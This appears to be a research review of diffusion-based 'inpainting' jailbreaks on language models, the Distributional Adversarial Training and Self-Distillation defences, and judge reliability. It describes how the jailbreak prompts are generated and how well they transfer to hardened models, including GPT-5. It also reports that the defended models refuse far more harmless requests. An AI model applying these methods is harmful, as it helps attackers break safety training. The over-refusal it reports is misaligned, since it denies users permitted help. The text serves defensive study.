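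Making so many attempts also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labelled one harmless answer in a thousand as harmful, and its errors were independent, then over 2,000 attempts it would report a success on 86% of behaviours even if no prompt had worked. The real judge can't be that error-prone on every kind of answer, because Best-of-N, with equally many attempts, scored only 2% on the MixAT model. But inpainting's 88% ASR on that model depends heavily on the judge, and fell to 45% when Lüdke and colleagues switched from the StrongREJECT judge to HarmBench's. Inpainting still did far better than Best-of-N on the MixAT model. The switch made less difference on Llama-3 with circuit breakers, where inpainting's ASR fell from 100% to 91%, and on Llama-3 with latent adversarial training, where it fell from 98% to 82%.

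Lüdke and colleagues tried to raise $\alpha$ by using the target model to score several candidate prompts at each denoising step and keeping the one most likely to produce the response. This worked no better than using the same number of queries on additional ordinary samples.

### The two fidelity assumptions

$\alpha$ is not guaranteed to be large enough to be useful, but Lüdke and colleagues argue that it should be, because language models learn from overlapping training data and so largely agree on which prompts go with which responses. They state this as two assumptions about total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which ranges from 0 to 1. If 75% of the true prompts for the soup recipe are questions, and only 60% of the surrogate's are, the distance is at least 0.15.

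Surrogate fidelity is the assumption that the generator's prompts for a fixed response $y^\star$ are close to the true ones:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(q(x \mid y^\star),\, p_\theta(x \mid y^\star)\big) \le \varepsilon_1.$$

Target fidelity is the assumption that the target model, whose response distribution is $P_f$, answers prompts much as the reference distribution $q$ would:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(q(y \mid x),\, P_f(y \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon_2 \quad \text{for all } x.$$

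Together they give a lower limit on the yield,

$$\alpha \ge q(S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2} \mid y^\star) - \varepsilon_1,$$

where $S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2}$ is the set of prompts whose average score under $q$ is at least $\tau + \varepsilon_2$.

The proof uses the fact that scores lie between 0 and 1, so changing the response probabilities by at most $\varepsilon_2$ changes a prompt's average score by at most $\varepsilon_2$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$, every prompt that scores 0.6 under $q$ scores at least 0.5 on the target. If such prompts make up 3% of the true prompts for $y^\star$ and $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.01, the surrogate must assign them at least 2% probability, and a hundred samples will include at least one with a probability of about 87%. If $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.05, the lower bound is negative and provides no guarantee.

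The last case may well be the normal one. Total variation is a strict measure for whole texts because small differences add up across tokens. If two models differ by 0.05 at each of thirty positions, the distance between their distributions over complete prompts can be as large as $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 0.79. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon_1$ or $\varepsilon_2$ directly, because both depend on the unknown $q$.

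Target fidelity has a more obvious problem, because if $q$ is the distribution of text on the internet, safety training deliberately moves a model away from it. An assistant that refuses to share the soup recipe hardly resembles $q$ on the question "How do I make tomato soup?" Lüdke and colleagues answer that the proof needs the assumptions only for high-scoring prompts, and that any reference distribution will do, even the safety-trained target's own. That choice makes $\varepsilon_2$ zero, but then the surrogate has to match the safety-trained model's remaining weak points, and there is no general reason why a model of web text should. The theory makes it plausible that one set of samples would work on many models, but the size of $\alpha$ for a well-defended model has to be measured experimentally.

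### Scale and instruction tuning

If surrogate fidelity matters, a generator that has learned more about text should find more prompts that succeed. Lüdke and colleagues tested three diffusion models against the ordinary Llama-3 8B and three hardened versions.

| Generator | Training tokens | Llama-3 8B | With latent adversarial training | With circuit breakers | With MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
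| Dream | 580 billion | 70% | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 99% | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Lüdke and colleagues take this as direct support for the theory. The generators rank in the order the theory predicts, but most of the difference is between Dream and LLaDA, which differ in more than scale. Dream was an autoregressive model before it became a diffusion model, and Lüdke and colleagues give this as a second reason for its poor results. LLaDA-MoE was trained on nearly nine times as much text as LLaDA and scored eight points higher on the MixAT model and two points higher on each of the other hardened models, where there was little room left to improve. A comparison of three generators can't separate the effect of scale from that of architecture or training history.

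Lüdke and colleagues also took unfinished prompts from successive denoising steps, gave them to Llama, and found that the answers became steadily more harmful as the prompts neared completion. They conclude that denoising by itself improves the prompt. But they measured only attacks that eventually succeeded, so some rise in harmfulness was bound to appear.

Fine-tuning for conversation has a clearer effect. Lüdke and colleagues found that instruction-tuned diffusion models, the versions meant for use as assistants, did poorly at inpainting, and they used base models throughout. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, attribute this to fine-tuning that puts blanks only in the response, so the network is no longer trained to fill in prompts. When they had the public LLaDA assistant fill in blanks ahead of a school maths problem,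 it produced end-of-text markers. Dream's assistant wrote text, but adding it to the worked examples lowered its accuracy on such problems from 79.3% to 54.3%.

Fujinuma and Sakaguchi then fine-tuned the assistant versions again, this time with blanks in both prompts and responses. They tested the model on a harmless task, completing the instructions for grading other models' answers, and compared the resulting grades with human ones. On the BigGen-Bench benchmark, the rank correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.08 for the public LLaDA and 0.55 after the new fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same data with blanks only in the responses gave 0.41, so a good part of the improvement came from practice at grading. On a second dataset, the two kinds of fine-tuning performed about equally with one template, but with another only the new kind was of much use (0.35 against 0.06).

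These results suggest that fine-tuning hides the ability to fill in prompts more than it destroys it. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi did not test whether the same repair would restore inpainting from harmful responses.

### Other ways to invert a response

Anyone who writes thousands of versions of a request will probably find some that work, so a diffusion model's success against hardened targets may be due to the number of attempts rather than to diffusion. To check this, Lüdke and colleagues had autoregressive models write 2,000 paraphrases of each behaviour, the same as the number of inpainting samples. On the MixAT model, paraphrases from Llama-3 8B reached an ASR of 12%, and those from a version with its refusals removed reached 20%, against 88% for inpainting. On the model with latent adversarial training, the figures were 34%, 59% and 98%.

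So the number of attempts alone doesn't explain the result, but the comparison is still not quite even. The ordinary Llama-3 refused to paraphrase many of the requests. Both paraphrasers were also instructed to preserve the original goal, whereas a diffusion model can write any text that fits before the response, including a heading or a made-up background story. The paraphrasers were given the request but not the response, so the experiment compares inversion with rewording. It doesn't show whether an autoregressive model that inverts would do as well.

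Some autoregressive models do invert. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, trained a model on text with the order of the tokens reversed. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, such a model computes

$$p(x \mid y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x^i \mid x^{i+1}, \dots, x^n, y),$$

starting with the last token. Given the soup recipe, it might write the question mark first, then "soup", "tomato" and "make", and finish with "How". It can sample prompts one token at a time without the approximations that diffusion needs. Lüdke and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, no earlier method obtained $q(x \mid y)$ from a generative model of the joint distribution. A reverse model trained on whole texts appears to be just that.

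The evidence for reverse models comes from much smaller systems. Pfau and colleagues used a reverse model with 160 million parameters to guide a search for openings that would lead Pythia-160m, a small model without refusal training, to produce toxic text. Their search made such text more probable than GCG did, and its openings transferred to Llama 2 more often. The workshop version of their abstract mentions the "inherent difficulty of reverse prediction", which may be one reason why few people train reverse models. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Ledom*, have since built reverse models with up to seven billion parameters, though to check and improve ordinary models' answers. A reverse model of that size could be compared with LLaDA on the same hardened targets, which would show much more about the value of diffusion than the paraphrasing test does.

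Li and colleagues kept the normal reading order and fine-tuned a model to predict the prompt from the response. They collected training pairs by running ordinary prompts through the target model and swapping input and output. Further training rewarded prompts that made the desired response more probable. Later rounds also penalised strategies found in earlier ones, which countered the drift toward "repeat after me" prompts. For the response "over the lazy dog", this allows both a request to repeat the phrase and the natural opening, "The quick brown fox jumps". With suitable weights on reward, variety and fluency, their training objective is the standard one for approximating $p(x \mid y)$.

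On part of AdvBench, Li and colleagues' prompts succeeded on every behaviour with Llama-3.1 8B and on 98% with Llama-3.3 70B. These targets had no adversarial training, so the figures can't be compared with inpainting's 88% on the MixAT model. Even Best-of-N reaches 100% on the ordinary Llama-3 8B. The main drawback of their generator is that it learns from one target and may need retraining for another, whereas a diffusion base model can be used as it is.

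That convenience is the best-supported argument for diffusion so far. DiffusionAttacker, a 2024 sequence-to-sequence diffusion model that rewrites harmful prompts, lacks it because it requires access to the target's internal activations and must be retrained for every target. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found only four published papers that use diffusion to generate attacks on language models.

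### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues divide successful prompts into two kinds. A data-specific prompt tends to come before a harmful response in the data that language models learn from. Since developers train on much the same data, such a prompt should work on many models. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to lead to a harmful response under $q$ but likely to do so in one particular model. If a soup kitchen wanted to keep its tomato soup recipe secret, "How do I make tomato soup?" would be a data-specific prompt, while a string of odd characters that happened to make one assistant recite the recipe would be model-specific.

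In symbols, let $\tilde q(x)$ be the probability of a prompt $x$ together with any harmful response under the data distribution, rescaled so that all such prompts add up to 1, and let $\tilde p_{\theta}(x)$ be the corresponding quantity for a model. Data-specific prompts have a high $\tilde q(x)$, and the models roughly agree with it:

$$\tilde p_{\theta_k}(x) \approx \tilde q(x) \quad \text{for each model } k.$$

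For a model-specific prompt, $\tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)$ is well above both $\tilde q(x)$ and the other models' values.

Nobody can compute $\tilde q(x)$, so researchers use transfer between models as a proxy for it. Lüdke and colleagues took prompts that GCG and PAIR had optimised against Llama-3 8B and tested them on five other models. Best-of-N and inpainting need no target model, so they could test the same prompts from these methods on all six models.

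| Method | Llama-3 8B | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen2.5 7B | With latent adversarial training | With circuit breakers | With MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 70% | 29% | 72% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| PAIR | 25% | 41% | 66% | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Inpainting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

GCG prompts optimised directly against Phi-4 Mini succeeded on 97% of behaviours, while those transferred from Llama-3 succeeded on 29%. The transferred prompts succeeded on 72% of behaviours on Qwen2.5, so even a method that fits its prompts to one model produces some that work on others. PAIR did better on both Phi-4 Mini and Qwen2.5 than on the model it had optimised against.

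PAIR also had only about twenty tries per behaviour, while inpainting had 2,000, which inflates the gap between them. Best-of-N is the fairest comparison because it also had 2,000. Its random character changes, such as shuffled letters and odd capitals, succeeded on every behaviour with the three ordinary models but mostly failed against latent adversarial training and MixAT. Hu and colleagues class Best-of-N as model-specific, which fits those failures but is an odd label for a method that doesn't use any information about the target model and works on three unrelated ones.

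Four of the six targets are versions of Llama-3 8B, so success on all of them partly reflects a shared origin. A test on GPT-5, which Lüdke and colleagues had no access to while generating the prompts, gives better evidence of transfer. With a hundred attempts per behaviour for each method and the model's reasoning set to the minimum, inpainting had an ASR of 53%, compared with 13% for Best-of-N, 4% for GCG and 1% for PGD, a gradient-based attack. Shared data could reasonably explain this result, but similar gaps in different companies' refusal training could too.

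If the prompts are data-specific, a developer can sample them once and use them for several models. They would also stay relevant after a model update, which is less likely for a string that GCG fitted to the old weights.

### Publication and release

Anyone can run the method that supplies this training data, without access to the model under attack. Lüdke and colleagues contacted the providers of public AI assistants before releasing their code. They have not released the generated prompts, and they redacted the examples in the paper. They defend publication because the idea is easy to carry out, others would probably have found it, and developers of diffusion models can still take account of it while few such models exist.

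They mainly advise those developers to release only instruction-tuned versions, or to suppress a model's ability to invert harmful responses in some other way, and to test for that ability before release. This advice is based on the finding that instruction tuning largely removes the ability to inpaint. But Fujinuma and Sakaguchi's results suggest that someone with the weights and modest computing power might be able to restore it. The LLaDA and Dream base models are already public, and reverse language models offer another way to invert responses. Some of the same researchers have also since made the generator's attacks stronger by tuning it toward harmful results.

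Withholding base models would also hinder defenders, since outside researchers need them to generate prompts for refusal training. Testing for inpainting before release doesn't have this drawback, and the developer would at least learn how effectively the new model could be used for attacks.

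## The case for training on diffusion-sampled prompts

Researchers working on image classifiers encountered the limits of a fixed training set several years before those working on language models. Adversarial training made classifiers resist small changes to their training images, but much of that resistance disappeared on new images. Adding images from a generative model to the training set helped classifiers resist such changes on new images too. Hu and colleagues' method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), applies this idea to text by running Continuous Adversarial Training (CAT) on diffusion-sampled prompts.

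### Generated images in adversarial training

An attack on an image classifier might change every pixel in a photo of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and still make the classifier answer "dog". Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many training examples it takes to resist such changes. They studied a simple mathematical case with two classes, each a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. A single example can be enough to classify ordinary new points well, but the number needed to resist small perturbations grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. The result holds for every learning algorithm, so a better attack during training can't make up for the missing examples.

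Generated images turned out to be a usable substitute for extra real ones. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained generative models only on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They then ran adversarial training on a mixture of the original images and new ones sampled from the models. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, their best classifier was right on 66.1% of test images, about nine points better than the previous best without outside images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.7% with a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*.

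This precedent is encouraging but loose. The CIFAR-10 test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a better test score shows directly that the extra pictures improved coverage. Nobody has a comparable collection of the harmful prompts that models will receive. The image experiments also used millions of generated pictures, while DAT trains on 1,600 generated prompts. But Gowal and colleagues trained their generators on only the 50,000 training pictures, whereas LLaDA was trained on a great deal of other text and can supply wordings missing from the harmful training set.

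### The two errors and the objective

Hu and colleagues describe the split between poor coverage and weak local search in words. One way to write it uses $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{emp}$ for the average loss that the search actually finds on the training prompts, which may be lower than the true worst case $\mathcal{R}_{emp}$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{pop} - \hat{\mathcal{R}}_{emp} = \underbrace{(\mathcal{R}_{pop} - \mathcal{R}_{emp})}_{\text{coverage}} + \underbrace{(\mathcal{R}_{emp} - \hat{\mathcal{R}}_{emp})}_{\text{search}}.$$

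In the earlier example, the loss was 0.1 on familiar wordings and 2 on the unfamiliar 30%. If a better search would have found a loss of 0.3 on the familiar wordings, the population risk is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.81$, which is 0.71 more than the developer believes. Weak search accounts for 0.20 of this difference and incomplete coverage for the other 0.51.

To improve coverage, Hu and colleagues first narrow $q$ to pairs that end in a harmful response. Drawing such a pair takes two stages: pick a harmful response $y$, then pick a prompt from $q(x \mid y)$. A dataset of harmful responses, $\mathcal{D}_{harm}$, can supply the first stage. For the second they use inpainting. The training objective is

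$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_{harm},\; x \sim p^{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{adv}(x + \delta,\, y,\, y_{ref};\, \theta) \right] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{KL}(\theta).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ consists of CAT's toward and away terms, with $y_{ref}$ as the refusal. The outer average addresses the coverage error and the inner maximisation addresses the search error. $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ replaces CAT's utility term. Instead of training the model to reproduce ordinary conversations word for word, it penalises any change in the probabilities that the original model gave to each next token:

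$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{ret}} \left[ D_{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right],$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before adversarial training and $\mathcal{D}_{ret}$ is a set of ordinary prompts. If the original model would have continued a soup recipe with "stir" 60% of the time and "whisk" 30% of the time, the term pulls the new model back toward those figures.

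Hu and colleagues also dropped CAT's cut-offs on the toward and away terms because they found this made models more robust. They made the same changes to the CAT model they used for comparison, so it differs from Xhonneux and colleagues' original.

### From a response to 1,600 prompts

The pipeline begins with the hundred harmful behaviours in HarmBench's training split, each paired with the opening of a harmful response. For the soup kitchen with a secret recipe, the opening might be "Sure, here is how to make our tomato soup". The base version of LLaDA writes 1,000 candidate prompts for each opening. The model to be trained answers every candidate, StrongREJECT scores the answers for harmfulness, and the sixteen highest-scoring prompts per behaviour go into the training set. This reduces 100,000 candidates to 1,600. Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and colleagues describe the filter as ranking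 prompts by how probable they make the harmful response. CAT then runs on the selected prompts, with conversations from the public UltraChat collection as the ordinary data.

How easy it is to find sixteen good prompts depends on the model. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, which develops a rival defence, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) generated 1,024 LLaDA prompts for each of the same hundred behaviours. They tested two models without adversarial training, and StrongREJECT flagged 10,820 answers from Qwen2.5 14B (about 11% of the prompts) and 6,501 from Llama-3 8B (about 6%). Both rates are higher than the 1.6% of prompts that DAT keeps, although some behaviours may still have had fewer than sixteen good prompts. Within each behaviour, 97% to 98% of the prompts were distinct, and about 1% were blank.

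### A bound on the population risk

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $\mathcal{R}_{diff}$ be the worst-case loss averaged over prompts from the diffusion model, and let $\mathcal{R}_{pop}$ be the same average over true prompts for harmful responses. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the total variation distance between the generator's prompts and the true ones is at most $\varepsilon$ on average over responses, then

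$$|\mathcal{R}_{pop}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{diff}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The proof starts with a single response, for which the two risks average the same loss over the same possible prompts but with different weights. A distance of $\varepsilon$ means that a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability must move to turn one set of weights into the other. In the worst case, all of it moves from a prompt with loss $-M$ to a prompt with loss $M$, which changes the average by $2M\varepsilon$. The same limit holds after averaging over responses.

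With $M = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. A developer who reduced the loss on generated prompts to 0.1 would know that the population risk was at most 0.3. But the distance between whole prompts may be much larger. In the earlier thirty-token example it was 0.79, which gives a limit of 3.16. This limit adds little, because two averages between $-2$ and $2$ can't differ by more than 4.

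The experiments also depart from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a bounded loss, but CAT's away term has no lower limit. Hu and colleagues note that a developer could clip the loss, but they removed the cut-offs that came closest to doing so. The theorem averages over harmful responses as they naturally occur, while the training uses one hundred fixed openings. If those openings fail to represent some harmful responses, $\varepsilon$ doesn't measure that gap in coverage.

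Filtering is the larger problem. The theorem covers prompts as the diffusion model samples them, and DAT throws away 98.4% of those. Let $A$ be the event that a sample survives the filter. Before filtering, $A$ has a probability of 0.016, and afterwards it has a probability of 1. The total variation distance between the unfiltered and filtered prompts is therefore

$$1 - 0.016 = 0.984.$$

By this calculation, which is not in Hu and colleagues' paper, the guarantee is very weak. Even if LLaDA matched the true distribution perfectly, the bound for the filtered set would be $2M \times 0.984$, barely below the $2M$ that holds for any two distributions.

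A developer could reasonably compare the filtered set only with true prompts that would also pass the filter, since the model already refuses most of the others. But conditioning on a rare event magnifies errors, because it divides every probability by the probability of the event. If the distance before filtering is $\varepsilon$, the distance afterwards can be as large as $\varepsilon / 0.016$ (again a calculation that the paper doesn't make). An $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 could grow to about 0.06, which would still be useful, but an $\varepsilon$ of 0.016 could grow to 1. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the filter. The filter may well be a good idea anyway, because Hu and colleagues found that training on the lowest-scoring prompts worked much less well.

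### Results on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5

Hu and colleagues tested their models on the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each of five attacks, then the share of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded. "Direct" means repeating the same request many times, word for word. The last column is the share of 250 harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

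| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
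| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

At least one attack succeeded on 36% of behaviours against Llama-3 trained with DAT, compared with 77% with MixAT, the next best method. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 18% and 75%. These differences are far too large to be due to chance in a test of a hundred behaviours.

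The row for diffusion prompts only is the ablation without perturbations. That model and the CAT model each had a combined ASR of 88%, meaning that at least one attack succeeded on 88% of behaviours. CAT failed against Inpainting, while the diffusion-only model kept Inpainting's ASR to 23% but failed against Best-of-N. Training with both diffusion prompts and perturbations reduced the combined ASR to 36%. Local search is therefore still necessary, and this result is the best evidence in the paper that coverage and search are separate problems.

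However, Inpainting's ASR was higher when the local search was added. It was 32% with DAT, nine points higher than with diffusion prompts alone. Hu and colleagues don't discuss this difference, which may be noise or may reflect competition between the two goals.

Nearly all of DAT's advantage over the earlier methods is against Inpainting, which draws its test prompts from the same generator that supplied DAT's training data. Hu and colleagues don't report a combined ASR for the other four attacks, but its possible range can be calculated from their separate figures. On Llama-3, the range is 8% to 18% for DAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT. On Qwen2.5, it is 5% to 8% for DAT and 5% to 7% for MixAT. Against those four attacks, DAT is about as good as MixAT and possibly slightly worse. DAT still does better than CAT on Qwen2.5 without Inpainting, since CAT's combined ASR is at least 14%.

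The training settings may explain some of the difference on Qwen2.5. Hu and colleagues write that they aligned the number of updates and the optimiser settings across methods. But the settings they list for that model give DAT twice as many search steps per prompt as CAT, and smaller batches. On Llama-3, the two methods used the same number of search steps but different learning rates and batch sizes.

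Hu and colleagues introduce DAT with two failures, requests in the past tense and requests in low-resource languages, but their five attacks include neither of these obvious tests. A model trained on web text that fills in prompts freely should produce some questions about the past, but it seems less likely to produce Zulu because the fixed response after the blanks is in English.

### The cost in harmless requests

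DAT makes models refuse many more harmless requests. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, Llama-3's compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, or 49 more refusals, and Qwen2.5's fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, or 71 more refusals.

CAT alone accounts for the whole loss on Llama-3, where its compliance was also 46.4%. On Qwen2.5, compliance with CAT was 54.4%, so DAT lowered it by another eight points. MixAT did worse than DAT on both models. Circuit breakers appear not to lower compliance, but Hu and colleagues point out that their developers used XSTest in training, so the figure is meaningless as a test. Fine-tuning on diffusion prompts without perturbations left compliance at 53.6%, so the local search seems to cause a good part of the loss.

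Scores on standard knowledge tests mostly changed little after DAT. Llama-3's MMLU score went from 63.8% to 63.9%, and Qwen2.5's fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. Qwen2.5's score on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 61.9% to 58.4%. Multiple-choice tests give a model little occasion to refuse, so these scores would barely reflect a change in how often it does.

A developer can tune DAT to refuse fewer harmless prompts, at some loss of robustness. Hu and colleagues varied the weight on $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ and the number of search steps, and plotted how many harmless prompts each resulting Llama-3 model answered against how many behaviours it withstood Inpainting on. At every level of helpfulness, DAT was more robust than CAT or MixAT. They add that even DAT models almost as helpful as the original were as robust as earlier methods. That result is modest, because the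 plot measures robustness only against Inpainting, which CAT withstood on only 12% of behaviours and MixAT on 23% in the main table. A developer who wants most of DAT's protection still has to accept a model that often refuses harmless requests.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the released DAT models on the same 250 prompts and found a larger drop in compliance than Hu and colleagues did, from 80.0% to 42.4% on Llama-3 and from 84.0% to 50.0% on Qwen2.5. The two groups' figures for the DAT models are close, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues' figures for the original models are much higher, perhaps because a different model graded the answers.

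They also break down Qwen2.5's refusals by prompt type, with 25 prompts of each type. With DAT, refusals rose from 12% to 88% on harmful-sounding acts in a harmless setting, such as a video game, from 0% to 76% on requests for definitions, and from 0% to 56% on questions about historical events. They rose less, from 8% to 20%, on prompts with double meanings, such as killing a frozen program. DAT seems to teach the model to avoid whole topics, somewhat as refusals of past-tense requests can spread to harmless questions about history.

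### How far to trust the judge

DAT selects its training prompts with StrongREJECT, which also scores the test. Suppose StrongREJECT flagged any answer that mentions onions. The filter would keep prompts that lead to talk of onions, and DAT would train the model to refuse them. The model would then score better on the test because it said less about onions, whether or not it had become safer. A method that trained without the filter would not get this advantage.

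The judge makes many mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected answers that four ordinary models gave under five attacks, kept those that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and had people label them. People considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of the judge's flags were correct. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and its description of the ratings both indicate that most were harmless.) The labellers weren't especially strict, since they counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to help, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked.

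Four other judges then evaluated the same answers and did little better than chance. Combining their verdicts didn't help because they tended to make the same mistakes. This result somewhat understates the judges' overall accuracy, because it covers only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged and excludes the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But an ASR depends on how judges classify these borderline flagged answers.

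*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), a second study that used hand labels, reports that automated judges can overstate ASR by up to 213%. In that worst case, a true ASR of 15% would be reported as 47%. A single author assigned the labels, without knowing which attack or defence had produced each answer.

These errors affect some models more than others. Since one flagged answer is enough for a success, the chance that a behaviour is truly broken depends on how many answers were flagged. If each flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that the behaviour is broken is 22% with one flag and about 92% with ten. Attacks on a weak model usually produce many flags per behaviour, so its high ASR is probably close to the truth. On a robust model, a behaviour may count as broken because of a single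 mistaken flag.

This could mean that DAT's real advantage is larger than reported, since some of the 36% on Llama-3 may be false alarms, while CAT's 88% probably contains fewer. It is harder to rule out that the judge missed harmful answers. Both human studies labelled only answers that a judge had flagged, and neither shows how often StrongREJECT misses a harmful one. If DAT had taught models to be harmful in ways that the judge misses, these studies would not have detected it.

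There is some evidence against that worry. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sent the hundred JailbreakBench requests to the DAT version of Qwen2.5 a thousand times each, 99.7% of the answers were the same one-sentence refusal, which any judge could easily tell apart from compliance. But these were plain requests, not attacks, and neither *A Coin Flip for Safety* nor Hu and colleagues had people label the answers of a DAT model under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also leaves out adversarially trained models and Inpainting. Schwinn and Günnemann worked on both DAT and the human study, so they are well placed to fill this gap.

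### Adversarial Self-Distillation

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' criticism starts from the identical refusals. DAT trains on one fixed refusal and one fixed harmful response per prompt, so it doesn't directly control how the model treats any other response. Qwen2.5 learned one wording more than it learned to refuse in general, since the DAT version gave its stock refusal a higher probability than the original model did and every other wording of a refusal a much lower one.

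Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested models by supplying the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. With eight tokens supplied, the DAT version of Qwen2.5 no longer refused outright. It usually failed harmlessly, by stopping or repeating the same word over and over, and complied in only a small share of cases.

Their own method, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), uses two copies of the model. The student receives an attacked prompt $\tilde{x}$, such as the soup question with a string of odd characters attached, and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the plain question $x$ and the student's answer so far. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by lowering

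$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written before token $t$, and $T$ is the length of the answer. (The full version adds some corrections and only uses answers that StrongREJECT flags.) If the student has already written "Sure, soften an onion", the teacher may still prefer to go on with "actually, I can't share that", and the student learns to turn back from there. This only works if the teacher would refuse. For Llama-3, Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave the teacher an extra instruction to do so. A second term keeps the student close to the teacher on harmless prompts.

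The table gives their results on JailbreakBench, with the released versions of the older defences tested in the same way.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 91% | 92% | 99% | 29% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
| DAT | 6% | 35% | 1% | 1% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
| ASD | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
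| DAT, then ASD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3 8B, original | 59% | 70% | 100% | 37% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 11% | 56% | 0% | 4% | 92% | 96% | 52.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 48% | 59% | 14% | 92% | 98% | 79.2% |
| DAT | 2% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| ASD | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

An independent measurement by Akhondzadeh and colleagues partly confirms the original result for DAT. DAT's combined ASR on Llama-3 is about half that of latent adversarial training or circuit breakers, and Inpainting succeeds against it even less often than Hu and colleagues reported. But DAT's combined ASR is higher than first reported, at 44% rather than 18% on Qwen2.5 and 47% rather than 36% on Llama-3, mostly because of PAIR. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' version of PAIR is much stronger against every model they tried, including the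 original models, so the increase doesn't show a weakness specific to DAT. They didn't test CAT or MixAT, so it isn't known how well those would resist the same attacks.

PAIR works by rewording, so its 35% and 38% are poor results for a method meant to cover new wordings. This weakness is clearer in the attacks that Akhondzadeh and colleagues collected for training, which target the hundred HarmBench behaviours that DAT itself had trained on. Inpainting, which samples prompts from a diffusion model, produced 10,820 flagged answers from the original Qwen2.5 and 14 from the DAT version, a reduction by a factor of nearly 800. PAIR, which uses another model's rewordings, produced 909 and 130, a reduction by a factor of only seven.

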